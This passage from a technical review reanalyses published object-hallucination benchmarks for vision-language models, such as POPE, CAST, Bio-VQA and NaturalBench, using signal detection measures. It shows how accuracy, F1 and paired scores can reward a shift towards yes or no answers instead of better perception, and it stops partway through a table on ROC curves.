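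### Recovering the rates from a published table

Few papers on object hallucination report d′ or c, but many report accuracy and yes-rate. On a balanced test, these give the hit rate, H = accuracy + yes-rate − ½, and the false-alarm rate, F = yes-rate − accuracy + ½.

The result can be checked simply because POPE's three splits use the same questions about present objects, so a model that answers deterministically must have the same hit rate on all three. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding, the figures published by Yin and colleagues give hit rates of 76.3%, 76.2% and 76.2%, which agree within rounding. For Qwen-VL-Chat with the rule that turns near-ties into yes, they give 82.0%, 82.2% and 83.2%. Rounding can't explain the 83.2%, so conclusions about that model need more caution.

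Some papers report accuracy and F1 but no yes-rate. On a balanced test, the yes-rate is then

yes-rate = [(1 + F1)/2 − accuracy] / (1 − F1)

Rounding matters more here because the divisor is small for good models. On the random A-OKVQA questions, Yin and colleagues report an accuracy of 88.6% and an F1 of 88.1 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. They report a yes-rate of 45.1%, while the formula gives 45.8%.

### Higher accuracy with a lower d′

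The next table applies these formulas to LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's random COCO questions, all with greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues published the accuracies and yes-rates. The other columns are calculated from those figures and are not in their paper. Self-Introspective Decoding, a second contrastive method, degrades the input by removing most of the image tokens instead of adding noise.

| Method | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
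|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 | 0.66 |
| Visual contrastive decoding (noise) | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% | 2.46 | 0.19 |
| Self-Introspective Decoding | 87.9% | 42.4% | 80.3% | 4.5% | 2.55 | 0.42 |
| Tie-to-yes rule | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.8% | 4.6% | 2.67 | 0.35 |

All three changes raised accuracy but lowered d′. The unmodified model leaned strongly towards no, and the highest accuracy possible at its d′ was Φ(2.75/2), or 91.5%, so it had plenty of room to gain accuracy by answering yes more often. Visual contrastive decoding raised the hit rate by 8.7 points and the false-alarm rate by 5.7 points, so accuracy rose by half the difference, 1.5 points.

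This supports the concern in *CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark for contrastive decoding, that evaluations may count a higher rate of yes answers as reduced hallucination. On these questions, the method more than tripled the rate at which the model answered yes about absent objects.

Self-Introspective Decoding and the tie-to-yes rule can be compared without any theory, because their false-alarm rates are almost the same. The tie-to-yes rule finds 83.8% of the objects that are present, and Self-Introspective Decoding finds 80.3%.

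### When the two distributions have different spreads

The tie-to-yes rule only moves the threshold, so the theory in its simplest form predicts that d′ should stay at 2.75, but it fell to 2.67. Yin and colleagues designed the rule as a change that could not reduce hallucination. It records a yes whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" differ by less than a set amount. If that amount is 0.2 and the two words share all the probability, the rule records a yes whenever "yes" has more than 40%, which is the same as lowering the threshold for the margin from 0 to −0.41.

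The likely reason is that one of the assumptions is wrong. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is independent of bias only if both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. They particularly doubt the second condition, which we cannot test with a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates. Measuring both rates at two thresholds on the same questions allows a rough test.

Let the evidence for absent objects have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the evidence for present objects have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ. With the threshold at t,

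- z(F) = −t
- z(H) = (μ − t)/σ = μ/σ + z(F)/σ

On a graph of z(H) against z(F), all thresholds therefore lie on one straight line with a slope of 1/σ. If the spreads are equal, the slope is 1 and d′ is the same at every threshold. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the tie-to-yes rule raises z(F) from −2.03 to −1.68 and z(H) from 0.72 to 0.99. The slope between these two points is 0.27/0.35, or about 0.77, so the evidence for present objects is about 1.3 times as spread out as the evidence for absent ones.

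The same calculation gives a slope of about 0.77 on the popular split and 0.73 on the adversarial one. All three estimates are rough. On the random split, the rule added only about 38 false alarms, and rounding alone in the published figures allows any slope from 0.71 to 0.85. Still, each split uses different absent objects, and all three slopes are clearly below 1.

POPE's "yes" labels are wrong far more often than its "no" labels, which may be part of the explanation. An object labelled present but missing from the image will usually produce little evidence, which stretches the distribution for objects labelled present downwards. Small and half-hidden objects would have a similar effect.

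With a slope of 0.77, d′ falls by 0.23 for every increase of 1 in z(F), even if the model's ability is unchanged. This accounts for the drop of 0.08 with the tie-to-yes rule. Visual contrastive decoding raised z(F) by 0.61, so a pure threshold shift would have lowered d′ by about 0.14. The actual drop was 0.29, so the unequal spreads account for about half of it.

The other half suggests a real loss. On the line, a false-alarm rate of 7.8% corresponds to a hit rate of 88.3%, but visual contrastive decoding reached only 85.0%, which is about 50 fewer hits among the 1,500 present objects. The next table shows how far the hit rate of visual contrastive decoding was above or below the line for each of the three models in the study. Each line runs through that model's results for greedy decoding with and without the tie-to-yes rule.

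| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −3.3 points | −2.0 points | −1.7 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | −0.8 points | −2.7 points | −2.2 points |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | +1.3 points | +0.8 points | −0.8 points |

The comparison for LLaVA-1.5-7B is less certain because it extends the line beyond the two points that define it. For the 13B model, the tie-to-yes rule moved the threshold further than contrastive decoding did, so the comparison stays between the two points, and the contrastive decoding result is still below the line. For Qwen-VL-Chat, contrastive decoding is hard to distinguish from a threshold shift. Contrastive decoding does not clearly improve sensitivity in any of the three models.

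The formula for visual contrastive decoding suggests that the method could reduce sensitivity by changing the threshold for a yes answer from question to question. The new margin is (1 + α) times the margin for the real image minus α times the margin for the noisy one, where α sets the strength of the method. With α = 1, the model says yes if the real margin is more than half the noisy margin. Noisy images mostly lead to "no", which lowers the threshold on average and produces more yes answers.

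But the noisy images also contain information. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 76.7% accuracy on them with a yes-rate of 28.2%, so it still found 54.9% of the present objects and wrongly answered yes for only 1.5% of the absent ones. Present objects therefore tend to have higher noisy margins than absent ones, so their thresholds are higher too. Subtracting the noisy margin removes some of the evidence the model needs.

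### Do changes of bias leave d′ alone in other tests?

*Represented but misread* (2026) tested this assumption on text-only language models that judged whether a text was written by AI. The prompt stated what share of the texts were AI-written, and the experiment changed this figure from 20% to 80%. This should make a model more likely to answer "AI" but no better at recognising AI texts.

The criterion, c, moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly the same answer to every text, whatever share the prompt stated. Across all 72, c moved by 1.19 on average. d′ moved by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, and its change was statistically reliable in 28 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons where the model's answers were never nearly all the same, c shifted reliably every time and d′ only three times, by an average of 0.10.

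Changing the prompt is less clean than moving a threshold, because new wording can also affect how the model processes the text. Still, the results suggest that the split between d′ and c works fairly well, and that a d′ difference of about 0.1 is too small to interpret when c has also moved. The tie-to-yes rule changed d′ by a similar amount.

### CAST as a contrasting case

*CAST*, which uses captions to guide attention to the image, gives a different result. Its appendix contains full counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B on two splits, so the rates don't have to be recovered from other scores. The paper does not report d′ or c; the values below are calculated from its counts.

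| Split | Method | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | None | 90.7% | 18.3% | 86.2% | 2.23 | −0.21 |
| Popular | CAST | 85.1% | 8.0% | 88.6% | 2.45 | +0.18 |
| Random | None | 89.3% | 13.1% | 88.1% | 2.36 | −0.06 |
| Random | CAST | 86.0% | 5.5% | 90.2% | 2.68 | +0.26 |

Bias alone does not explain CAST's gains on the popular and random splits. On the popular split, moving the threshold could have raised the baseline's accuracy by about half a point, to 86.7%, whereas CAST raised it by 2.4 points. On the random split, the baseline's accuracy of 88.1% was already the highest that moving the threshold could achieve, and CAST still added 2.1 points.

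Unequal spreads weaken the case for a gain in sensitivity but do not remove it. If the slope is 0.77, as for LLaVA-1.5-7B in the other study, the best possible accuracy from a threshold shift rises to 87.4% on the popular split and 88.4% on the random split, both still below CAST's results. At CAST's false-alarm rate on the popular split, a pure threshold shift would give a hit rate of 82.5%, compared with the actual 85.1%. This difference of 39 questions could be due to chance, but the difference of 75 questions on the random split is harder to explain by chance.

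The criterion moved away from yes, as the paper argues, but on the popular split the model ended up almost as biased towards no as it had been towards yes. On the random split, it went from hardly any bias to a bias towards no. The rise in d′ is better evidence for the method than the change in bias.

The baseline is uncertain. In the paper's main results, unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B has an accuracy of 81.88% and an F1 of 80.06 on the popular split. These imply a yes-rate of 41% and a c of +0.37, so the model leans towards no, but another table has it leaning towards yes on the same split. CAST raises d′ from either baseline, but the size of the gain depends on which one is right.

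Sampling could also explain part of the increase, because removing randomness from word choice raises d′ even if perception stays the same. In the sampling experiments by Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a d′ of 2.16 on the random COCO questions. Adding only the plausibility constraint, which drops unlikely words, raised d′ to 2.39, about the same as the 2.37 with full contrastive decoding. Greedy decoding gave a d′ of 2.75.

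The main results in *CAST* use sampling for both the baseline and the method. The next table compares the d′ values implied by these results with those for greedy decoding in the other study.

| Split | Baseline in *CAST*, sampling | CAST, sampling | Unmodified model, greedy (Yin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.14 | 2.62 | 2.75 |
| Popular | 1.95 | 2.41 | 2.40 |
| Adversarial | 1.65 | 2.01 | 2.05 |

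With CAST, the sampled model reaches about the same level as the unmodified model without sampling. The two studies' criteria differ, but at CAST's false-alarm rates, the line for greedy decoding predicts hit rates within about 2 points of CAST's on all three splits. CAST may make the model more certain of its answers, so that sampling changes fewer of them, or it may improve the evidence itself. The studies may also differ in their prompts and readouts.

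Running CAST and its baseline with greedy decoding on POPE would show how much of the gain remains. The paper does list greedy baselines for two other tests, where CAST raised accuracy from 54.18% to 58.17% on medical images and from 74.31% to 77.54% on reading text in images. These gains suggest the method does more than counteract sampling, although accuracy alone does not show whether they come from sensitivity or bias.

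The way the settings were chosen is another reason for caution. The paper's steering strength and number of attention heads were selected by comparing accuracies on POPE's adversarial questions, then kept the same for its other tests. A search for the highest accuracy favors settings that happen to place the threshold well, as well as settings that raise d′.

### Small samples and rates of 0 or 1

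The formulas don't give finite values when the hit rate or false-alarm rate is 0 or 1, because z(0) is minus infinity and z(1) is plus infinity. MultiModal-GPT said yes to every question on two POPE splits, so both of its rates are 1 there. Small tests produce rates of 0 or 1 more often, even when the model is neither perfect nor completely biased.

The log-linear correction avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of yes answers and 1 to the number of questions, separately for present and absent objects, so x yes answers to n questions give a rate of (x + 0.5)/(n + 1). With no false alarms in 100 questions, the corrected rate is 0.5/101, or about 0.5%, and z(F) is −2.58. An alternative changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2n) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2n).

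*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared the two corrections in simulations with 20 to 400 trials. The log-linear correction was usually closer to the true d′, and its estimates were always too low on average. The alternative's could be too high or too low. With a true d′ of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the alternative's average estimate was 0.56. Advocates of the log-linear correction recommend applying it whether or not any rate is extreme, so, as Hautus notes, it treats all data equally.

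The correction makes the calculation possible but adds no information. For a model that always answers yes, it gives a d′ of 0, which is reasonable, and a c that depends mainly on the size of the test. With 1,500 questions of each kind, c is −3.40. With 100 of each kind, it is −2.58, although the model's behavior is identical.

Low false-alarm rates make d′ imprecise even when they are not zero. *To See or To Please* used 200 questions for each POPE split. Its results for Phi-3.5-Vision on the random split imply 76 hits and 2 false alarms, each out of 100 questions, which gives a d′ of 2.76. One more false alarm would lower d′ to 2.59, and one fewer would raise it to 3.03. The 95% margin of error is about ±0.6, larger than any difference between methods in the tables above. For the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 1,500 questions of each kind, the margin is still about ±0.16. Comparing two methods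 on the same questions is more precise than these margins suggest, but it requires the individual answers, which most papers do not publish.

### Bio-VQA: separating the two from the start

Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, use d′ and c in their benchmark, Bio-VQA. One part shows a model two photographs and asks whether they show the same individual animal. The pairs come from five catalogues of wild animals, including whale sharks, leopards and Grevy's zebras, and half of them show the same animal. Rayeed and colleagues chose d′ because a model that answers yes to every pair gets 50% accuracy without looking at the photographs. They apply the log-linear correction to all rates and pool the counts from the five catalogues before calculating an overall d′.

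For randomly chosen pairs, the average d′ of the 18 models was only 0.40. Two of the models show why accuracy can mislead.

| Model | d′ | Accuracy | Ceiling, Φ(d′/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.696 | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.655 | 55.9% | 62.8% |

The larger model has much higher accuracy, but the two models have similar d′. The smaller one loses almost 7 points of accuracy because its threshold is in the wrong place. The formula for accuracy implies that the magnitude of its c is about 1.27. If it leans towards yes, as 17 of the 18 models do, it said yes to about 94% of the pairs that showed the same animal and 83% of those that did not. Moving the threshold would make the smaller model much more useful for this task but would not improve Qwen3-VL-32B.

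The benchmark also has a hard version, which uses pairs of different animals that look alike and pairs of photographs in which the same animal looks different. On this version, d′ was negative for 17 of the 18 models, ranging from −0.93 to −0.09. Random guessing would give a d′ near 0. A negative value means the models answered "same" more often for different animals than for the same one, so they were probably responding to general resemblance instead of individual markings. MegaDescriptor, a model built to recognise individual animals, did no better, with a d′ of −0.97 on the zebra pairs.

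Rayeed and colleagues also found that c became more negative as the pairs became harder, and concluded that models answer yes more often on harder tasks. But the models may not have lowered their thresholds, because c measures the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two distributions, and the midpoint depends on the questions. On POPE, c for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding falls from 0.66 on the random split to 0.49 on the popular split and 0.31 on the adversarial split, although the model, its threshold and its hit rate stay the same. The absent objects give more evidence for yes on the harder splits, which moves the midpoint closer to the threshold. Values of c are best compared on the same questions. In Bio-VQA, the models' margins would show whether the threshold moved or only the evidence did, but the benchmark records only yes/no answers.

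## What accuracy, F1, balanced and paired scores reward

Most papers on object hallucination report one or two scores calculated from the final yes/no answers, rather than d′ and c. The model's threshold affects all of these scores, but by different amounts, and a change that shifts the threshold can raise one score while lowering another.

### Scores for single questions

On a test with equal numbers of present and absent objects, the common scores depend only on the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. The table gives each score's formula and the results of two programs that don't use the image.

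| Score | Formula on a balanced test | Always yes | Always no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (H + 1 − F) / 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | (H + 1 − F) / 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Youden's J | H − F | 0 | 0 |
| F1 | 2H / (1 + H + F) | 66.7 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | (H − F) / √[(H + F)(2 − H − F)] | 0 | 0 |
| Yes-rate gap | (H + F)/2 − 1/2 | +50 points | −50 points |

Accuracy and balanced accuracy differ only on unbalanced tests. If the right answer is yes for a share p of the questions, accuracy is pH + (1 − p)(1 − F), while balanced accuracy is the average of H and 1 − F. On the unbalanced Pascal VOC questions, a program that always answers no gets 75% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy. The same program would get 56% to 58% accuracy on POPE's adversarial and random splits with the corrected labels.

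Balanced accuracy therefore corrects for the mix of questions but not for a model's answer bias. A better-placed threshold raises the score on any mix, even if sensitivity stays the same.

Youden's J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it is just as sensitive to answer bias, even though a program that always answers yes and one that always answers no both score 0. The tie-to-yes rule raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE's random split by 2.5 points, so it raised J by 5 points.

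The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the model's answers and the correct answers, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. For a constant answer the formula gives 0/0, which evaluators usually count as 0. On a balanced test, MCC equals J divided by 2√[yes-rate × (1 − yes-rate)]. This divisor is largest, at 1, when the yes-rate is 50%, so if two models have equal accuracy, the one with the more lopsided answers gets a slightly higher MCC.

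### Why F1 favours yes

In terms of counts, the formula for F1 is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Correct "no" answers do not appear in this formula, although they are what a hallucination test should encourage. On a balanced test, F1 can also be written in terms of accuracy and the yes-rate:

F1 = 1 − 2 × (1 − accuracy) / (1 + 2 × yes-rate)

F1 equals accuracy when the model answers yes to half the questions, is lower than accuracy when it says yes less often, and is higher when it says yes more often. If two models make the same number of errors, the one that says yes more often therefore gets a higher F1 score.

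The next table shows the effect for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's adversarial COCO questions. The accuracies and yes-rates come from Yin and colleagues, and the other scores are calculated from those figures.

| Method | Yes-rate | Accuracy | J × 100 | F1 | MCC × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 83.6% | 67.2 | 82.3 | 67.9 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 53.1% | 81.9% | 63.8 | 82.4 | 63.9 |
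| Self-Introspective Decoding | 47.9% | 82.3% | 64.6 | 81.9 | 64.7 |
| Tie-to-yes rule | 50.1% | 83.6% | 67.2 | 83.6 | 67.2 |

Visual contrastive decoding added about 132 hits and 183 false alarms. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points but F1 hardly changed, so reporting only F1 would hide the loss. The tie-to-yes rule raised F1 by 1.3 points without changing accuracy. With the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, the rule raised F1 from 82.7 to 84.7 even though accuracy fell from 84.3% to 83.9%.

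The change in F1 also depends on which answer counts as positive. When "no" is the positive answer, visual contrastive decoding lowers F1 from 84.7 to 81.3. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, point out that F1's asymmetry between the two classes causes problems when both kinds of error are serious, as when classifying tumours as benign or malignant.

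Suppose a model's probabilities are calibrated, so that the object is present in 30% of the questions where the model gives "yes" a probability of 30%. To maximise accuracy, the model should say yes above 50%, but the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 the model can reach. F1 is twice the number of correct yes answers, divided by the sum of the number of present objects and the number of yes answers. If an object has a probability s of being present, changing the answer from no to yes adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2s to the numerator. This raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the current F1, which means s must be greater than half the current F1.

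F1 can't exceed 100, so this threshold is never above 50%. A calibrated model with a best F1 of 84 should say yes whenever the probability is at least 42%, even though it will usually be wrong on questions between 42% and 50%. The threshold also depends on the rest of the test. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, nearly every item has a probability of 50%, the best F1 is about 67, and any item above 33% should get a yes. On an easier set of questions, an item just above 33% might get a no.

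A model with no information provably gets its highest expected F1 by always saying yes. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* shows how large the effect can be, using faulty readouts of LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B. The readout that always recorded yes got an F1 of 66.7 and the one that always recorded no got 0, but both had an accuracy of 50%.

### Measures of the yes-rate

Several benchmarks report how far the yes-rate is from its correct value. Li, Zhou and colleagues use the prediction balance offset, which is the yes-rate in percent minus 50, for POPEv2, their test with covered objects. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the yes percentage difference, which subtracts the true share of yes questions instead, so it also works for unbalanced tests. On a balanced test, a program that always answers yes gets +50 by the first measure and +0.5 by the second.

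A gap of zero means only that false alarms and misses are equally common, which is true of both a perfect model and one that answers by coin flip. The gap can also shrink even if the criterion doesn't change. With c fixed at 0.5, the yes-rate is 17 points too low for a model with a d′ of 1, but only 7 points too low for one with a d′ of 3, because the better model makes fewer errors of both kinds. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that a method has reduced answer bias. Higher accuracy is similarly weak evidence that the method has improved perception.

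Guan and colleagues also measure the share of wrong answers that are yes. They regard a value near 0.5 as a sign of robustness, and a program that always answers yes gets 1. The measure is not very informative for accurate models, since a model with only two errors in 3,000 questions would also get 1 if both wrong answers were yes.

Papers also express the gap in different units. Chan and colleagues give it as a percentage of the correct yes-rate, so their "+15.80" for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's adversarial split means the model answered yes 57.9% of the time, 7.9 points above the correct 50%.

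### Paired questions

A paired test matches a question whose answer is yes with a similar one whose answer is no, and gives credit only if the model gets both right. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and one that answers by coin flip scores 25% on average.

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pairs each image with two questions, one whose correct answer is yes and one whose correct answer is no. Each of its 14 subtasks, which range from counting objects to translating text, is scored by adding accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly, to accuracy+, the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly. The maximum is 200 points. A program that always says yes gets 50 points per subtask, all from accuracy, or 500 of the 2,000 points for the ten perception subtasks. Coin flips would average 75 points per subtask.

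HallusionBench repeats the same question with different versions of an image. It has 1,129 questions about 346 images, 181 of which human experts edited to change the right answer. Some questions, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, can be answered without an image, so an altered map shows whether the model relies on the map or on memorized facts. A question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the image. When the benchmark appeared in 2023, GPT-4V scored 31.42% and every other model scored below 16%.

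NaturalBench combines the two approaches by asking two questions about each of two similar images. *VaPR* describes four accuracy scores for the benchmark: single answers, both questions about one image, one question across both images, and all four answers together. Random guesses would score 50%, 25%, 25% and 6.25%, respectively. BEAF compares photographs before and after an editor digitally removes an object. *MVH-Bench*, from *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), scores pairs of questions about one view and groups of four questions across views.

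POPEv2 also has matched images, but its published scores count the original and the covered image as separate questions, so a program that always answers yes still gets 50% accuracy and an F1 of 66.7.

Another way to make pairs is to negate the question. In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rewrote POPE's questions in negative form, which reverses every right answer, and tested 20 versions of nine models. The correlation between the models' accuracies on the two forms was only 0.356. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 50.0%. Its yes-rate fell from 32.5% to 2.1%, but would have risen to 67.5% if the model had understood both forms and answered consistently.

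Yan and colleagues attribute such results to the models' answer bias, but trouble with negation could also cause them. The model Otter scored 66.1% on the original questions and 46.1% on the negated ones. Answer bias alone can't push accuracy below chance (50%) on a balanced test, so Otter was probably ignoring some of the negations.

### How a threshold shift raises paired scores

A model that always gives the same answer earns no credit on a paired score, but changing a model's threshold can still raise its score. For example, a model might have a yes/no margin of +6 for a photograph with a cup and +1 for the same photograph without it. With a threshold of 0, the model says yes both times and earns no credit. With a threshold of 3, it gets the pair right, although its margins haven't changed. A pair counts as correct only when the threshold lies between the two margins.

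If the two answers in each pair are statistically independent, then

paired accuracy = H × (1 − F)

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's random split, this product is 0.75 with no added method, 0.80 with the tie-to-yes rule, and 0.78 with visual contrastive decoding, even though contrastive decoding lowered d′. POPE has no such pairs, so these are the scores that the same hit and false-alarm rates would give on a paired test.

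Paired scores are more sensitive to the threshold than accuracy is. The next table shows how scores change when a model with a d′ of 2 loses a bias towards "no". The table assumes that answers are independent, and the group of four consists of two pairs, as in NaturalBench.

| Score | c = 0.5 | c = 0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.2% | 84.1% | 2.9 points |
| Both answers of a pair right | 64.5% | 70.8% | 6.3 points |
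| All four answers of a group right | 41.6% | 50.1% | 8.5 points |

A large gain in a paired score therefore doesn't prove that perception improved. A forced choice between the two images would avoid this problem because it depends only on which image has the higher margin.

In practice, the answers in a pair are rarely independent, since the two images or questions resemble each other. Paired accuracy must still lie between H − F and the smaller of H and 1 − F. The lower limit holds because a pair fails only if it contains a miss or a false alarm, so the share of failed pairs is at most (1 − H) + F.

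These limits let us estimate the paired scores missing from POPEv2. The false-alarm rates, ranges and d′ values in the table below are calculated from the published results.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | F1 | Balance offset | Possible paired accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% | 51.0% | 72.2% | 77.4 | +23.2 | 44.4–49.0% | 1.66 |
| InternVL2-8B | 84.8% | 35.8% | 74.5% | 76.9 | +10.3 | 49.0–64.2% | 1.39 |
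| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% | 35.8% | 79.4% | 82.1 | +15.2 | 58.8–64.2% | 1.97 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% | 5.8% | 91.3% | 91.0 | −2.9 | 82.6–88.4% | 2.77 |

InternVL2-8B has higher accuracy than LLaVA-1.5-7B, and its paired accuracy can't be lower, but its F1 and d′ are lower. LLaVA-1.5-7B has a higher F1 partly because it says yes so often. Its higher d′ suggests that it may also separate the original and covered images slightly better and lose accuracy because its threshold is badly placed. The 0.27 difference in d′ is barely small enough to be due to chance with 500 images of each kind. Qwen2-VL-2B has a much clearer lead, since it comes first on every score.

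### Attention changes on six paired benchmarks

Chan and colleagues' method moves attention from the start of the prompt to the image and the question. They tested it on six paired benchmarks: the four described above, Winoground, and SugarCrepe, which pairs one image with two slightly different captions. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Their paper gives accuracy for single answers, paired accuracy and yes-rate. With these and the true share of yes questions, p, it is possible to recover the hit and false-alarm rates even for an unbalanced test:

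- H = (accuracy + yes-rate − 1 + p) / 2p
- F = (1 − p − accuracy + yes-rate) / 2(1 − p)

The last column of the table is calculated this way, assuming that every reply was a yes or a no. Each cell shows the result without and with the attention change.

| Benchmark | True yes share | Yes-rate | Accuracy | Paired accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 34.1% | 44.7% → 32.6% | 83.7% → 88.4% | 78.6% → 84.7% | 2.21 → 2.30 |
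| HallusionBench | 42.2% | 89.8% → 59.6% | 45.6% → 53.3% | 9.8% → 19.1% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| NaturalBench | 50% | 85.7% → 66.7% | 60.2% → 66.0% | 21.6% → 34.6% | 1.05 → 0.93 |
| SugarCrepe | 50% | 92.0% → 85.7% | 57.5% → 62.8% | 15.2% → 25.9% | 1.60 → 1.55 |
| Winoground | 50% | 95.4% → 75.4% | 53.4% → 57.9% | 7.4% → 19.5% | 0.84 → 0.51 |
| MME | 50% | 42.3% → 29.0% | 79.0% → 72.8% | 30.8% → 21.5% | 1.67 → 1.59 |

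On the first five benchmarks, the model had answered yes too often, and both accuracy scores rose when it did so less. Paired accuracy nearly doubled on HallusionBench and more than doubled on Winoground. But d′ rose only slightly on two of the five and fell on the other three. On NaturalBench, the attention change gave a hit rate of 83%, while moving the baseline's threshold to match its false-alarm rate would have given about 86%.

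The other methods in the comparison fit the same pattern. Chan and colleagues tried six changes to the model's attention on NaturalBench, including doubling the attention to the image. Across these six and the unmodified model, paired accuracy rises with every drop in yes-rate, from 20.7% at a yes-rate of 86.3% to 34.6% at a yes-rate of 66.7%.

MME's paired accuracy of 30.8% cannot come from the same answers as 79.0% accuracy on a balanced test, because that accuracy implies a paired accuracy of at least 58%. Both published values fit a sample of 130 pairs, far fewer than the 1,187 in the full test.

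The single-answer scores for MME still fit a threshold shift, because accuracy fell while d′ hardly changed. A push towards yes should then have helped, but Yin and colleagues found that visual contrastive decoding lowered the same model's MME perception score from 1,475 to 1,390 under greedy decoding. They attribute the drop to the model having no initial bias on MME. If the model leaned towards no, as Chan and colleagues found, the lower score would suggest a loss of sensitivity.

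Chan and colleagues also tested their method on POPE, where accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.1% on the adversarial split but fell from 88.0% to 87.8% on the popular split and from 90.4% to 88.7% on the random split. Although d′ rose on all three splits, by 0.09 to 0.18, this isn't reliable evidence of better perception. d′ assumes that the evidence for present and absent objects is equally spread out, and the results with the tie-to-yes rule showed that it probably isn't. The slopes between the results with and without the attention change are 0.70, 0.75 and 0.82, close to the 0.73 to 0.77 found with that rule, so on POPE the method looks much like a stricter threshold for yes.

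These figures agree with the paper's main claim that attention to the start of the prompt contributes to the bias towards yes. Its further explanation, that the method gives the model better access to fine detail, has less support. The paper's evidence is that the internal representations of the image and the text became less similar, but this does not show that the model separated right from wrong captions better. Moving attention only to the question also worked better than moving it only to the image on four of the five benchmarks with gains, and the two were almost equal on the fifth, BEAF. The yes/no margins for each pair would show whether the model's evidence had improved.

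### What NaturalBench can show about VaPR

*VaPR* relies more on the yes-rate for its argument. It describes a preference-training method that uses 30,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, GPT-4o changed a few words in a correct answer to make it wrong, keeping the length and style almost the same. The researchers trained six models to prefer the original answers, and they attribute the shift from yes to no on NaturalBench to better perception and reasoning.

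Some of the results support them, because the trained models also improved on tests that do not ask for a yes or no. For example, LLaVA-1.5-13B rose from 62.5% to 64.6% on CV-Bench, which covers counting, spatial relations and distance. A shift in the yes/no threshold cannot explain that gain. The evaluation used greedy decoding throughout, which rules out sampling as a cause.

The swing may also have come from the training data, which included equal numbers of yes and no answers to reduce the bias towards yes. This balance could have moved the threshold directly. Balanced examples alone were not enough to improve the score, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same correct answers lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's NaturalBench result from 12.7 to 12.2, while preference training raised it to 14.5. But preference training could have moved the threshold more effectively than ordinary fine-tuning did. The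 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 had both the largest swing towards no and the largest gain, from 14.9 to 18.2, and a threshold shift would also produce this pattern.

The POPE result is also inconclusive. The F1 of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 85.9 to 85.4 after the training, but its accuracy could have stayed the same or risen if the model said yes less often, because F1 falls with the yes-rate when accuracy is fixed. For example, at an accuracy of 86%, a fall in the yes-rate from 50% to 45% lowers F1 from 86.0 to 85.3.

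A drop in the yes-rate from above 50% to below it is hard to interpret without the hit and false-alarm rates. On a balanced test, a yes-rate below 50% means that misses outnumber false alarms. False alarms may have fallen while hits held steady, which would be a real improvement, or hits may have fallen sharply.

In Chan and colleagues' NaturalBench results, the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B had a hit rate of about 96%, a false-alarm rate of 75% and an accuracy of 60%. Moving only its threshold until the yes-rate was 45% would lower the hit rate to about 65% and the false-alarm rate to 25%, and raise accuracy to about 70%. A model that discriminated better, with 85% hits and 5% false alarms, would have the same yes-rate but an accuracy of 90%.

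The paper would therefore benefit most from adding the hit and false-alarm rates on NaturalBench before and after the training. Better perception would raise d′ or, without any assumptions about the spreads, reduce false alarms with no loss of hits. A further check would use the original model's margins to choose its best threshold on separate questions. If the original model with that threshold got the same four NaturalBench scores as the trained model, the gains on that test could be explained without better perception.

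## Comparing models across all thresholds

Accuracy, F1 and paired scores measure a model at a single threshold. If researchers save the yes/no margins as well as the answers, they can calculate the hit rate and false-alarm rate at every threshold. They can then compare two models regardless of where each model's threshold lies.

### Building an ROC curve

An ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. Sorting the questions by margin and lowering the threshold past one question at a time traces the curve. Each question about a present object raises the hit rate, and each question about an absent object raises the false-alarm rate. The table shows these steps for model A from the invented dining-room example, starting from a threshold so high that the model always answers no.

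| Threshold just below | Object passed | In the image? | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
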